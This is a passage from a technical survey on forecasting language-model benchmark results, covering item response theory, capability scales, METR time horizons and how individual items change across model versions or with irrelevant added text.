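The largest of these datasets is WILD, the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset, which Krumdick and colleagues assembled by running 65 language models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They used it to test their version of multidimensional item response theory. In each of 20 rounds, they estimated the item properties from the results of 55 models and treated the other ten as new. The method gave each new model a few items from 16 tasks, choosing each item based on the model's answers so far. It then predicted the model's results on 112 other tasks.

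After 16 answers, the predicted task scores were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 answers by less than 6. Choosing items partly by their length cut the tokens needed to get within 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000. That is a large reduction for anyone who wants a rough profile of a new model across many subjects.

The method calculates a chance of success for every item, but the main results compare only the average chance on each task with the share of items the model solved. Krumdick and colleagues chose this measure because task scores are easier to interpret and closer to how people use benchmarks. Another of their tests shows how little this measure reveals about single items. The new model answered some items from one task, and each method predicted its score on 128 held-out items from the same task. The table gives the average error in percentage points,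 with each formula using its best way of choosing items.

| Predictor | After 16 answers | After 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every item in the task | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| One-parameter formula | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Two-parameter formula | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Several abilities | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The predictor in the top row doesn't distinguish between items in a task, so its AUC within the task is 0.5. Yet after 128 answers its average error is 4.1 points, compared with 3.4 for the method with several abilities, which has a separate difficulty for every item. Average errors of this size therefore don't show how well a method predicts results on single items.

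Some of the remaining error comes from chance. If the mean p(1 − p) is 0.15, as in the earlier example, someone who knew every pass probability exactly would still miss the score on 128 items by 2.7 points on average. The best methods may be close to that limit for total scores, but that wouldn't show how well they predict single answers. Their item predictions are probably much better than a constant, since they use 55 other models' answers to the same items. Calculating an AUC or a Brier score within each task from the same predictions would show how good they are.

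The 112 held-out tasks are new only to the tested model. The 55 other models have answered every item in them, and the method estimates the items' difficulties from those answers, so it cannot predict results on a new task that no model has answered. It only has to carry over its estimate of the tested model's abilities from one task to another, which it does fairly well. With 128 answers, the version with several abilities had a lower error than the two-parameter formula on every task. The tested models were a random selection from the whole pool, not stronger than the ones used for fitting, and the main analysis left out models built for long reasoning. A small trial with one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy.

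### Chance, wrong answer keys and new kinds of item

When a model's answers vary from run to run, even a predictor that knows every pass probability can't reach an AUC of 1. Take again the model that passes the easier half of a benchmark with probability 0.9 and the harder half with probability 0.3. Three quarters of the items it solves come from the easier half, and seven eighths of those it fails come from the harder half. The AUC of the true chances is then

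(0.75 × 0.875) + ½ × (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) ≈ 0.81.

The first term covers the pairs in which the solved item is from the easier half and the failed one is from the harder half. The rest covers the ties. So an AUC of 0.8 could be nearly the best possible for one model and mediocre for another that answers consistently. An evaluator has to ask each question many times to find out which is the case. *PredictaBoard*, *Beyond Scores* and WILD all record a single right-or-wrong result for each model and item.

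Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the randomness of language models may limit how well anyone can predict their results on new kinds of question. Randomness alone can't explain the drop in AUC they found, because it lowers the AUC on familiar questions too. It would explain the drop only if the models answered unfamiliar kinds of question more randomly, which could be tested by having them answer questions of both kinds several times.

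Wrong answer keys also limit how well success can be predicted, and they matter more as models improve. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly but the key is wrong for 4% of them, then in 100 questions the grader will record about five real mistakes as failures, along with about four correct answers. Nearly half of the recorded failures then come from errors in the key, which can't be predicted from the text of the question. *PredictaBoard* examined questions that GPT-4o got wrong despite a confident prediction of success, and found that many were short and seemed straightforward. It attributes these failures to the model, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.

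Item response theory can handle an item with a faulty answer key if earlier models have been tested on it. If all of them failed the item, the safest prediction is that the next one will fail too. Krumdick and colleagues leave such items out when they fit their formula and predict the result that all the earlier models had. That usually predicts the mark correctly, but it doesn't show whether the model can answer the question. Automatic grading causes a similar problem with free-form answers, since a program that looks for an exact phrase can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

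Success is still hardest to predict on new kinds of item, and there is the least evidence for the longest tasks. WILD consists mainly of short tasks with clear answers, and Krumdick and colleagues warn that planning over many steps or using tools may require abilities that its items don't measure. *PredictaBoard* cites a 2024 report by Bansal and colleagues that people could not reliably anticipate the failures of a software engineering agent, a system that does programming tasks by itself.

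An assessor's output doesn't show when a question is unlike those it was trained on. It can assign a 0.9 chance of success to an unfamiliar kind of task as easily as to a familiar one. The only safeguard is to test it on some items of the new kind whose answers are known, and this doesn't take many. With 50 solved and 50 failed items, an AUC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is small enough to distinguish it from guessing.

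## Can the results of a model that does not yet exist be forecast?

Assessors and item response models need at least a few answers from the model they are predicting. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large training run has only a plan for the new model and the results of older ones. Forecasters have used this information to predict total scores, in the best cases to within two or three points. Results on single items are much harder to predict, partly because two training runs with the same plan produce models that fail different items.

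### Putting all benchmarks on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for forecasting only for a short time, because models soon go from scoring near zero to scoring near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It applies the two-parameter formula from item response theory to whole benchmarks. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which takes the place of an item's discrimination. The paper anchors the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 83%.

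The capability of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A forecaster can extend this trend and put the predicted capability into the formula. On a made-up benchmark with difficulty 3 and slope 2, a model with GPT-5's capability of 2.65 would score 33%. A leading model one year later, with a capability of 3.20, would score 60%.

A developer can also start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ten times the compute added 0.39 units on average, with estimates for the three families ranging from 0.28 to 0.46. Better algorithms add roughly 0.3 units a year at the same compute, so the developer also has to guess how good the new recipe will be.

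The paper suggests refitting the scale to item results, so that splitting a benchmark in two would no longer double its weight. For now it uses average scores because many benchmarks publish nothing else. Its forecasts therefore don't show which items a model will solve.

A single capability score also can't show what a model specialises in. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81. R² is the share of the variation in the results that the predictions account for, where 0 means they are no better than always predicting the mean. But the team calculated this figure using scores it had already used for fitting, so it doesn't measure how well the method forecasts.

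### Learning from records of earlier experiments

A forecaster can train a program on past results instead of choosing a formula. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) did this in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, using 56,143 results from BIG-bench that covered 51 models from six families on 313 tasks. Their neural network predicted the score from the model's family, its number of parameters, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt.

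How well this worked depended on which results they held out. In the table, "typical error" means the root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors.

| Results held out for testing | Typical error (points) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random results | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| All results of some models on some tasks | 6.2 | 0.93 |
| All results of some families on some tasks | 7.4 | 0.89 |
| A block of families and tasks, in every combination | 8.4 | 0.86 |
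| Everything about GPT-3 200B | 13.1 | 0.70 |
| Everything about PaLM 535B | 27.1 | 0.15 |

The random split is easy because, when the network has to predict a model's score on a task with two worked examples, its training data may already include that model's scores on the same task with one and with three. Even in the fourth row, the training data includes results for the same model families on other tasks.

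The last two rows, from an appendix by Ye and colleagues, come closest to forecasting an unbuilt model. When they held out GPT-3 200B, the records still contained a larger model, PaLM 535B. When they held out PaLM 535B, the records contained no model of that size and only two smaller PaLM models. The forecasts were then hardly better than using PaLM's average score for every task. Adding just a tenth of PaLM's own results to the training data raised R² to 0.68. These models date from 2020 to 2022, and the network had no information about their training data or compute. The result shows how misleading a random split can be, but it is weak evidence about how accurate forecasts would be with fuller information.

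### Forecasting from a description of the test

Sometimes the test doesn't exist yet either. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave language models a written description of a test and asked them to predict the score, from 0 to 100. The 2,290 descriptions, drawn from published papers, covered the task, data, metric and prompting method but left out the test's name and all results.

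GPT-5's predictions were off by 14.7 points on average for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 for results from 2025. Always predicting the average score gave errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. That baseline is slightly too easy to beat, because predicting the median would give a lower absolute error. Seven doctoral students who predicted 20 scores each were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average score on the same questions.

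A forecast with an error of 15 points can't reliably distinguish a 70% score from an 80% one. For a model that solves 70% of a benchmark, running it on six randomly chosen items gives an equally accurate estimate of the total. Forecasting from descriptions is therefore useful mainly before anyone has written the items. It can also help someone choose which test to build, since GPT-5 was well above chance at predicting which of two parts of the same benchmark would get the higher score.

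The forecasts respond to the description's content. When Park and colleagues changed only the number of answer options, from 2 up to 20, the predicted scores tended to fall as options were added in all 50 cases, with an average drop of 15.6 points. However, the forecasts were for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so they tested prediction of a known model's results on new items. Good results on that problem don't establish that anyone can forecast a new model.

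### Why smooth progress can look erratic on single items

Developers can forecast an unbuilt model's training loss very well. This loss measures how little probability the model gives to the text it is trained to predict, and it falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates why the same models' scores on multiple-choice tests do not follow a smooth curve.

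To score a multiple-choice item, the evaluator takes the probability the model assigns to the text of the right option, out of everything it could write. The evaluator then divides this by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right option's share. The item counts as solved if that share is the largest.

This made-up item has two options:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
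|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Right option's share | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Result | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of the right option rises at every step, and a forecaster could extend that trend, but the medium model fails because the probability of the wrong option rose even more. If the right option out of four has a probability of 0.4, the model answers correctly when the other three share the remaining 0.6 equally, but incorrectly when one of them has all of it. Forecasting the result on an item therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option too.

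Schaeffer and colleagues took five families of models and twelve benchmarks, and calculated how closely each item's score followed compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right option had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of items. The right option's share of the probability given to all the listed options reached that level on only 40% of items, and right-or-wrong results did so on fewer still. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

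Part of the last drop comes from using rank correlation on results that can only be 0 or 1. Suppose a family has eight models and only the largest solves an item. The results never get worse as compute increases, but their rank correlation with compute is only 0.58, because seven 0s and a single 1 can't closely match eight levels of compute. This doesn't explain the fall from 90% to 40%, because the share can take any value between 0 and 1.

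Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that shifts among the wrong options don't average out over a benchmark. They are right that a total can't be calculated from average probabilities alone, because each result depends on which option has the highest probability on that item. But if the shifts on different items are mostly unrelated, their effects on the total largely cancel, and it can still rise smoothly. The correlations were for single items, so they aren't evidence about totals.

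### Items that larger models get wrong

A larger model can also be reliably worse on an item, although a single comparison can't establish this. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tested versions of BERT, an early language model, on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. In a single comparison, the largest version did worse than the next largest on 4.5% of items. But two copies of the next-largest version gave different answers on about 8% of items when trained with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the training data.

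They therefore trained 50 models of each size, using ten seeds for pretraining and five for fine-tuning on each task. An item's accuracy was the share of these models that solved it. To estimate how many apparent declines were due to chance, they formed two groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. Both groups had the same mix of sizes, so any difference between them was due to chance.

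The main comparison combined the five models from each pretraining seed into one. The largest version's overall accuracy was 10 points higher than the smallest's, but it was at least 40 percentage points worse on 4.22% of items. Chance explained 0.35% of items, leaving about 3.9%. Wrong or debatable labels explain only some of these declines. When one of the researchers checked the most extreme cases by hand, 66% had clearly correct labels, compared with 86% of other items.

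An item's past trend helped a little in predicting its next change. Among items on which the medium-sized model had similar accuracy, those that had improved more up to that size also tended to improve more beyond it. The correlations were between 0.03 and 0.33, and reached 0.40 when the model sizes were closer together. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variance, so extending each item's trend would give weak forecasts.

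The same data imply a limit on the accuracy of item forecasts for models that don't exist yet. For the largest version, the variance of a single result across seeds, averaged over items, was 0.050. This is the mean of p(1 − p), where p is the item's accuracy across seeds. The best yes-or-no forecast for an item is wrong with probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never less than p(1 − p). So someone who knew every item's accuracy exactly would still expect to be wrong about at least 5% of one new model's results. The total score varied between seeds by only about 0.2 points.

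This uncertainty would remain even if each finished model always gave the same answer to the same question, because the forecaster can't know which model the training run will produce. The 5% applies to small classifiers from 2021. Training a current frontier model 50 times would cost far too much, so the figure for those models is unknown.

### Grouping items by how they improve

Results on single items are noisy, but a group of items that improve in the same way may follow a smooth curve. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ByteDance, uses this idea to forecast the results of a model with 70 billion parameters from those of eight smaller models.

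Each small model answered every question 100 times. The share of right answers, listed from the smallest model to the largest, forms the item's difficulty profile. The team grouped items with similar profiles and fitted one curve to each group:

success rate = g + (1 − g) × e^(−a × compute^(−b) − c)

Here g is the rate from guessing, a and b determine how the rate rises with compute, and c sets the ceiling. As compute grows, the term with a and b approaches zero. With g = 0.25 and c = 0.1, the curve levels off at 93%.

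The curve comes from the loss on the right answer, which is minus the logarithm of that answer's probability. It works best when the items in a group have similar losses. If two items have losses of 0.1 and 2.1, their success rates, ignoring guessing, are 0.90 and 0.12, which average 0.51. But their average loss of 1.1 corresponds to a success rate of 0.33. If the losses are 1.0 and 1.2 instead, the two calculations differ by less than 0.2 percentage points.

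Some groups showed almost no improvement in the small models, or followed a curve too unreliable to extend. The team left these groups out, forecast the total for the remaining items, and converted it into a total for the whole benchmark using the relationship between the two totals in existing models. The next table shows the errors in the predicted totals for the 70-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks.

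| Method | Mean error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast the training loss, then the score | 5.29 | 9.39 |
| One exponential curve per benchmark | 3.10 | 6.00 |
| One curve per benchmark, fitted to repeated answers | 5.02 | 8.80 |
| Several joined power laws per benchmark | 5.17 | 13.05 |
| Items grouped by difficulty profile | 1.55 | 2.68 |

An average error of 1.55 points is impressive for a model far larger than most of those used to forecast it. But the advantage over the single exponential curve depends heavily on how the team formed the groups. With K-means, a standard grouping algorithm, the mean error was 3.06, about the same as the curve's. The paper compares the grouping algorithms by their errors on the same 70-billion-parameter model, so some of the best one's lead may come from picking it on that model's results.

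The conversion step also makes the problem easier because it can draw on existing models such as Qwen2-72B, which is about as large as the model being forecast. A developer training the strongest model so far would have no comparable model to draw on.

The forecasts were less accurate for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The mean error was 3.11 points and the largest was 8.11, compared with 3.95 and 7.86 for the single exponential curve.

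The method uses item results throughout, but Xu, Chen and colleagues tested only its forecasts of total scores. Every item in a group gets the same forecast, and the items they left out get none. The groups they could extrapolate contained 94% of the items on MMLU-Pro but only 53% on BIG-Bench Hard. The forecast of the total score on BIG-Bench Hard was off by only 0.47 points, but nearly half of the benchmark's items had no individual forecast.

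### Predicting a task from the time a person needs

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, uses a feature that needs no earlier model results. It measures or estimates how long a skilled human takes to complete each task, then fits a logistic curve to a model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time)))

The horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. This is another item response formula, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. A model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7 has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

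The formula can predict a model's chance of success on a task that no model has attempted, as long as someone knows how long a person would need. But it gives a model the same chance on all tasks that take a person equally long. A half-hour programming task and a half-hour task that requires reading diagrams would both get 80%, even if the model could barely read diagrams.

For a future model, the forecaster also has to extend the trend in horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Again with a slope of 0.7, a current model with a 12-hour horizon has a 20% chance of succeeding at a 48-hour task. For a leading model eight months later, the forecast would be 63% with the faster trend and 37% with the slower one.

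METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so estimating it requires enough tasks both shorter and longer than that, and METR has few very long ones. Shorter tasks don't distinguish large horizons well. With a slope of 0.7, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve about 13 of 20 eight-hour tasks, a number that chance alone typically moves by two, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve about 16.

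Measured horizons have already reached this limit. METR's figures are about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of the company's Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, METR published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they were not robust.

The Epoch scale can be used to estimate horizons indirectly. On a random 40% of models held out from the fit, capability predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon with an R² of 0.85. The published formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. For the capability of 4.4 that the paper forecasts for October 2028, it gives about 1,900 hours, which is close to a full working year and far longer than any horizon METR's tasks could confirm.

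### Which forecasts have met later models?

The GPT-3, PaLM and ByteDance tests used models whose results the researchers already had. Withholding those results from the forecasting method is a reasonable substitute for waiting for new models, but it lets people adjust the method after seeing its errors. Park and colleagues did make real advance forecasts, for 79 newly published results that search engines had not yet indexed, though the new element was again the test rather than the model. GPT-5 with web search was off by 14.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for always predicting the mean.

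For the Epoch scale, the team extended the trend up to September 2024 and compared the forecast with the scores of the following year's models. The forecast was slightly too low. They deliberately chose a difficult date, just before the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering.

Scores published since then allow a rough check of the forecast of 0.55 units a year. Two Epoch AI pages, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), give public index scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 implies that one unit is about 23 index points. Thirteen months of growth at the forecast rate from GPT-5's score would give about 164, three points below Astra's score. The top of the paper's interval would have given 167. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so a difference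 of a point or two means little, but the forecast was again low.

Extending METR's earlier trend would also have produced forecasts that were too low, because horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. All these checks on later models concern a total or a single ability. None compares item-by-item forecasts made before a model's release with the items the model later solved.

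## How much change in individual items does a steady total hide?

The simplest forecast for a new version of a model is that it will solve the same items as the old one. Xu and Wu drew one answer from GPT-5.4 and one from GPT-5.6 Sol for each of the 300 items in IFBench, a test of following instructions. Sol solved 32 items that GPT-5.4 had missed, and missed 31 that GPT-5.4 had solved. Using GPT-5.4's total to predict Sol's gives an error of only one item, or 0.3 points. But using its results on individual items gives 63 wrong predictions, an item error of 0.21. Gains and losses cancel in the total, as false passes and false fails do in Theorem 2.1.

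Some of those 63 changes are prediction noise. To find the items that really changed, an evaluator has to run both versions on each item many times and compare the pass probabilities.

### Fifty answers from each of three GPT versions

In July and August 2026, Xu and Wu gave 900 items to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and collected 50 answers per item from each model. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and the 300 IFBench prompts. The requests to the three models differed only in the model name, and all three reasoned at medium effort.

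An item counts as reliably better or worse if the difference in right answers is statistically significant under Fisher's exact test and the estimated pass probability changes by at least 20 percentage points. A correction to the test keeps the expected share of false alarms among the items it flags below 5%. An item counts as practically equivalent if the 95% interval for the change lies entirely within 20 points of zero. All other items are inconclusive.

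| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in total (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Equivalent | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 77.0% | 9.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 55.7% | 24.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 80.4% | 7.6% |
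| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 57.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 76.8% | 7.6% |
| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 54.3% | 21.7% |

In every row, results improved on some items and worsened on others. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Omni-MATH but was reliably worse on 6 of the 100 problems. Sol scored 2 points lower than GPT-5.4 on IFBench but was reliably better on 32 of the 300 prompts.

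The second upgrade also reversed some of the changes from the first. On Omni-MATH, 23 problems changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 24 from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15 differ between GPT-5.4 and Sol. A company that skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen fewer changes than one that took both upgrades.

On IFBench, much of the loss in the second upgrade, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, comes from formatting. The official grader can apply its rules strictly, or loosely after tidying up surface details of the answer. The total fell by 3.9 points under the strict rules and by 0.04 points under the loose ones. Whether the affected items got worse therefore depends on how the answers are used. A stray line may break software that reads them, but a person would hardly notice it.

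### How far to trust these shares

To check their procedure, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 answers to each item from two versions, split them at random into two sets of 50, and classified the items again. They did this 1,000 times. In each of the nine comparisons, at least 95% of the random splits produced no "reliably changed" items.

That result was almost certain in advance, because when no item has really changed, every flag is a false alarm, and the correction for multiple tests allows any flags in at most 5% of repetitions. So the check mainly confirms that the procedure works as designed. In the real data, where many items did change, the same correction still lets through some false alarms, but they make up at most about 23 of the 457 changes in the table, too few to affect the overall result much.

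The shares are more likely to be too low than too high. If a model goes from 25 right answers out of 50 to 35, the observed shift is 20 points, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the item counts as inconclusive. A fall from 50 to 40 is the same size but has a p-value of about 0.001. Real changes in the middle of the range are therefore easy to miss, and on IFBench more than a fifth of the items are inconclusive.

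There was also no second batch of answers from any model to serve as a control. The answers were collected one model at a time over two weeks, starting with GPT-5.4 and ending with Sol. If OpenAI changed how it served the models during that time, the effect would look like a difference between versions.

The larger caveat is that Xu and Wu looked for benchmarks with items on which accuracy could rise or fall. They first tried 11 benchmarks with 30 items each and counted the items on which at least one of the three models got between 10% and 90% of ten answers right. They then picked the benchmark with the highest share of such items in each of three categories. These were SuperGPQA (43%), Omni-MATH hard (70%) and IFBench (57%). The share was 27% for GPQA Diamond, a widely used set of science questions, and 7% for MMLU-Pro.

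In the first upgrade, the share of items that reliably changed was about a third of the screened share on each of the three benchmarks. If that ratio held elsewhere, about 9% of the items on GPQA Diamond and 2% on MMLU-Pro would have changed. These are rough estimates from 30 items each, and they may be too low because the screening misses items that one version always fails and the next always solves.

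### Why a single ability can't move in both directions

Item response theory with one ability per model can't reproduce the table. When discriminations are positive, as Hofmann and colleagues require, an upgrade that raises the model's ability raises its chance of success on every item, though by different amounts. With a discrimination of 1, raising ability from 1 to 1.5 increases the chance of success from 50% to 62% on an item of difficulty 1, from 95% to 97% on an easy item of difficulty −2, and from 5% to 8% on a hard item of difficulty 4.

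Xu and Wu mention an anonymous paper under review, *Longitudinal evaluation of large language models*, that uses a statistical model of this kind to track 18 GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The estimated item changes between any two versions all have the same sign, even if results actually improved on some items and worsened on others.

Negative discriminations can partly explain why a model gets worse on some items when its ability rises. Xu and colleagues found some items with discriminations close to zero or below it when they fitted their reasoning-length model. An upgrade that raises ability would lower the chance of success on an item with negative discrimination, but every other upgrade that raises ability, in any family of models, would have to lower it too. Formulas with several abilities don't have this restriction, because an upgrade can improve a model's algebra and weaken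 its reading.

### The earlier study with ten answers

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had already compared versions of small open models. He tested two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions about physics, law, psychology and economics, and drew ten answers per question from each model. The total rose from 37.0% to 38.6% between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 44.9% to 47.7% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.

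He borrowed his criterion from clinical psychology, where therapists use the Reliable Change Index to judge whether a patient has improved by more than the measurement error:

index = change in pass probability / standard error of the difference

A change is reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. By this standard, 21% of the questions changed for Llama and 28% for Qwen, split fairly evenly between gains and losses. Llama got worse at physics and Qwen at law, but each family improved on balance in the other three subjects.

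The criterion is too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. Cacioli used one standard error for all the questions in a pair, and with ten answers per question, a shift of two counted as a change. If the pass probability is 0.5 in both versions, two sets of ten answers differ by at least two correct answers about half the time. He reports finding even more changes with separate standard errors for easy and hard questions, but a shift of two answers is still just as likely to occur by chance.

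Larger shifts are stronger evidence of real change. Among the questions classed as changed, the number of correct answers out of ten shifted by at least four on 71% for Llama and 84% for Qwen, or about 15% and 24% of all 2,000 questions. (The 15% uses the smaller of the paper's two counts of changed questions for Llama, 426 and 591.) If the chance of a correct answer stayed at 0.5, a shift that large would have a probability of about 12%, and it would be less likely for easier or harder questions, so most of these changes are probably real.

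His shuffling test for Qwen seems to contradict this, since he observed 254 losses and the shuffled labels produced up to 299, but the test may only have been able to show whether gains outnumbered losses, not whether the questions had changed. If you randomly choose which version came first for each of the 560 changed questions, the 95th percentile for losses is almost exactly 299. Shuffling this way can turn gains into losses and losses into gains, but the number of changed questions is always 560.

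Changes on individual questions were only weakly correlated between the Llama and Qwen families, at 0.11 across the 431 questions available for comparison. This is evidence against negative discrimination as the main explanation, because both families' totals rose, which should have caused scores on the same questions to fall in both.

### What a single answer per version misses

Most evaluators ask each question once. For the Llama pair, Cacioli compared his classification with single answers at temperature 0. The single answers missed 179 of the 425 changed questions (42%). They also flagged 329 questions as changed, of which 83 (25%) had not changed reliably. This 25% is the share of flags that were false, although Cacioli describes it as the share of unchanged questions that were falsely flagged, and Xu and Wu repeat his description. Single answers falsely flagged about 5% of the roughly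 1,570 unchanged questions.

The result was worse for the GPT models. Xu and Wu drew one of the 50 answers at random for each model and item. They then checked the flips against their full classification, adding up all nine comparisons.

| Classification from 50 answers | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | No flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliably better (255) | 120 | 8 | 127 |
| Reliably worse (202) | 10 | 87 | 105 |
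| Practically equivalent (1,868) | 25 | 26 | 1,817 |
| Inconclusive (375) | 66 | 54 | 255 |

Single answers showed no flip between right and wrong on 232 of the 457 reliable changes (51%), and flipped the wrong way on another 18. Only 207 of the 396 flips matched a reliable change in the same direction. A comparison of one answer with one other can never be statistically significant, which explains the result Xu and Wu stress, that none of the 457 changes is detectable from single answers. The flips are still informative, since an item that went from wrong to right was 12 times as likely to be reliably better as reliably worse.

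Cacioli recommends at least three answers per question, because the pass probabilities then rank the questions consistently. But three answers are too few to establish that the pass probability on any one question has changed. Even a rise from zero correct answers to three has a p-value of 0.10.

### Adding text that means nothing

Results on individual items can also change when the model stays the same. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put irrelevant text in front of benchmark questions. They used ten texts, each about 10,000 tokens long and made of random strings of three to eight letters. For each question, they collected 20 answers without added text and 20 with it, two for each of the ten texts.

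They took up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. For question i, the change is

Δᵢ = average pass probability with the added texts − pass probability without them.

The change in the total is the mean of Δᵢ over all N questions. Item instability ignores the signs:

item instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|) / N.

Worst-tail degradation sorts the questions by Δᵢ, takes the tenth with the largest falls, and averages those falls:

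worst-tail degradation = −(mean of Δᵢ over the worst tenth).

Suppose one of ten questions gains 40 points, one gains 10, one loses 10, one loses 40 and six stay the same. The total doesn't change, but the item instability is 10 points and the worst-tail degradation is 40 points.

Both item-level measures come out above zero even if the added text has no effect. If a model has a 0.5 probability of passing a question with and without the text, its pass rates on two sets of 20 answers still differ by about 13 points on average. Chance inflates worst-tail degradation further, because picking the worst tenth of questions selects those whose pass rates happened to fall. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise floor by drawing both sets from the answers given without added text. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average result from the measured value. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro,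 the measured worst-tail degradation was 36.8 points and the noise floor was 10.6, which leaves 26.2.

Another correction chooses the worst tenth using half of the answers and measures the fall on the other half. This gave a fall of 29.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.9 to 38.1. Subtracting the noise floor probably removes slightly too much, because bad luck adds less to the measured fall when the worst tenth is full of real falls. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, in points.

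| Model | Accuracy without text | Change in total | Item instability | Worst tenth, floor subtracted | Worst tenth, split answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | 20.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | 26.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
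| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | 20.6 |

GPT-4.1 is the clearest case of a steady total. Rounded to the nearest tenth of a point, its accuracy did not change, but its pass probability fell by an average of about 20 points on the 50 worst-affected of the 500 questions.

Before the noise correction, GPT-5.4 had an item instability of 6.7 points and a change in total of −2.1, so questions whose scores fell took 4.4 points off the total and those whose scores rose added 2.3. The worst tenth of questions accounted for 3.7 of the 4.4 points lost.

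Invented words can even help a model, as when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points in total from them on GPQA Diamond. Low instability isn't always a good sign. GPT-4.1 had an instability of only 1.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but it solved just 3.8% of the questions, so it had few correct answers to lose.

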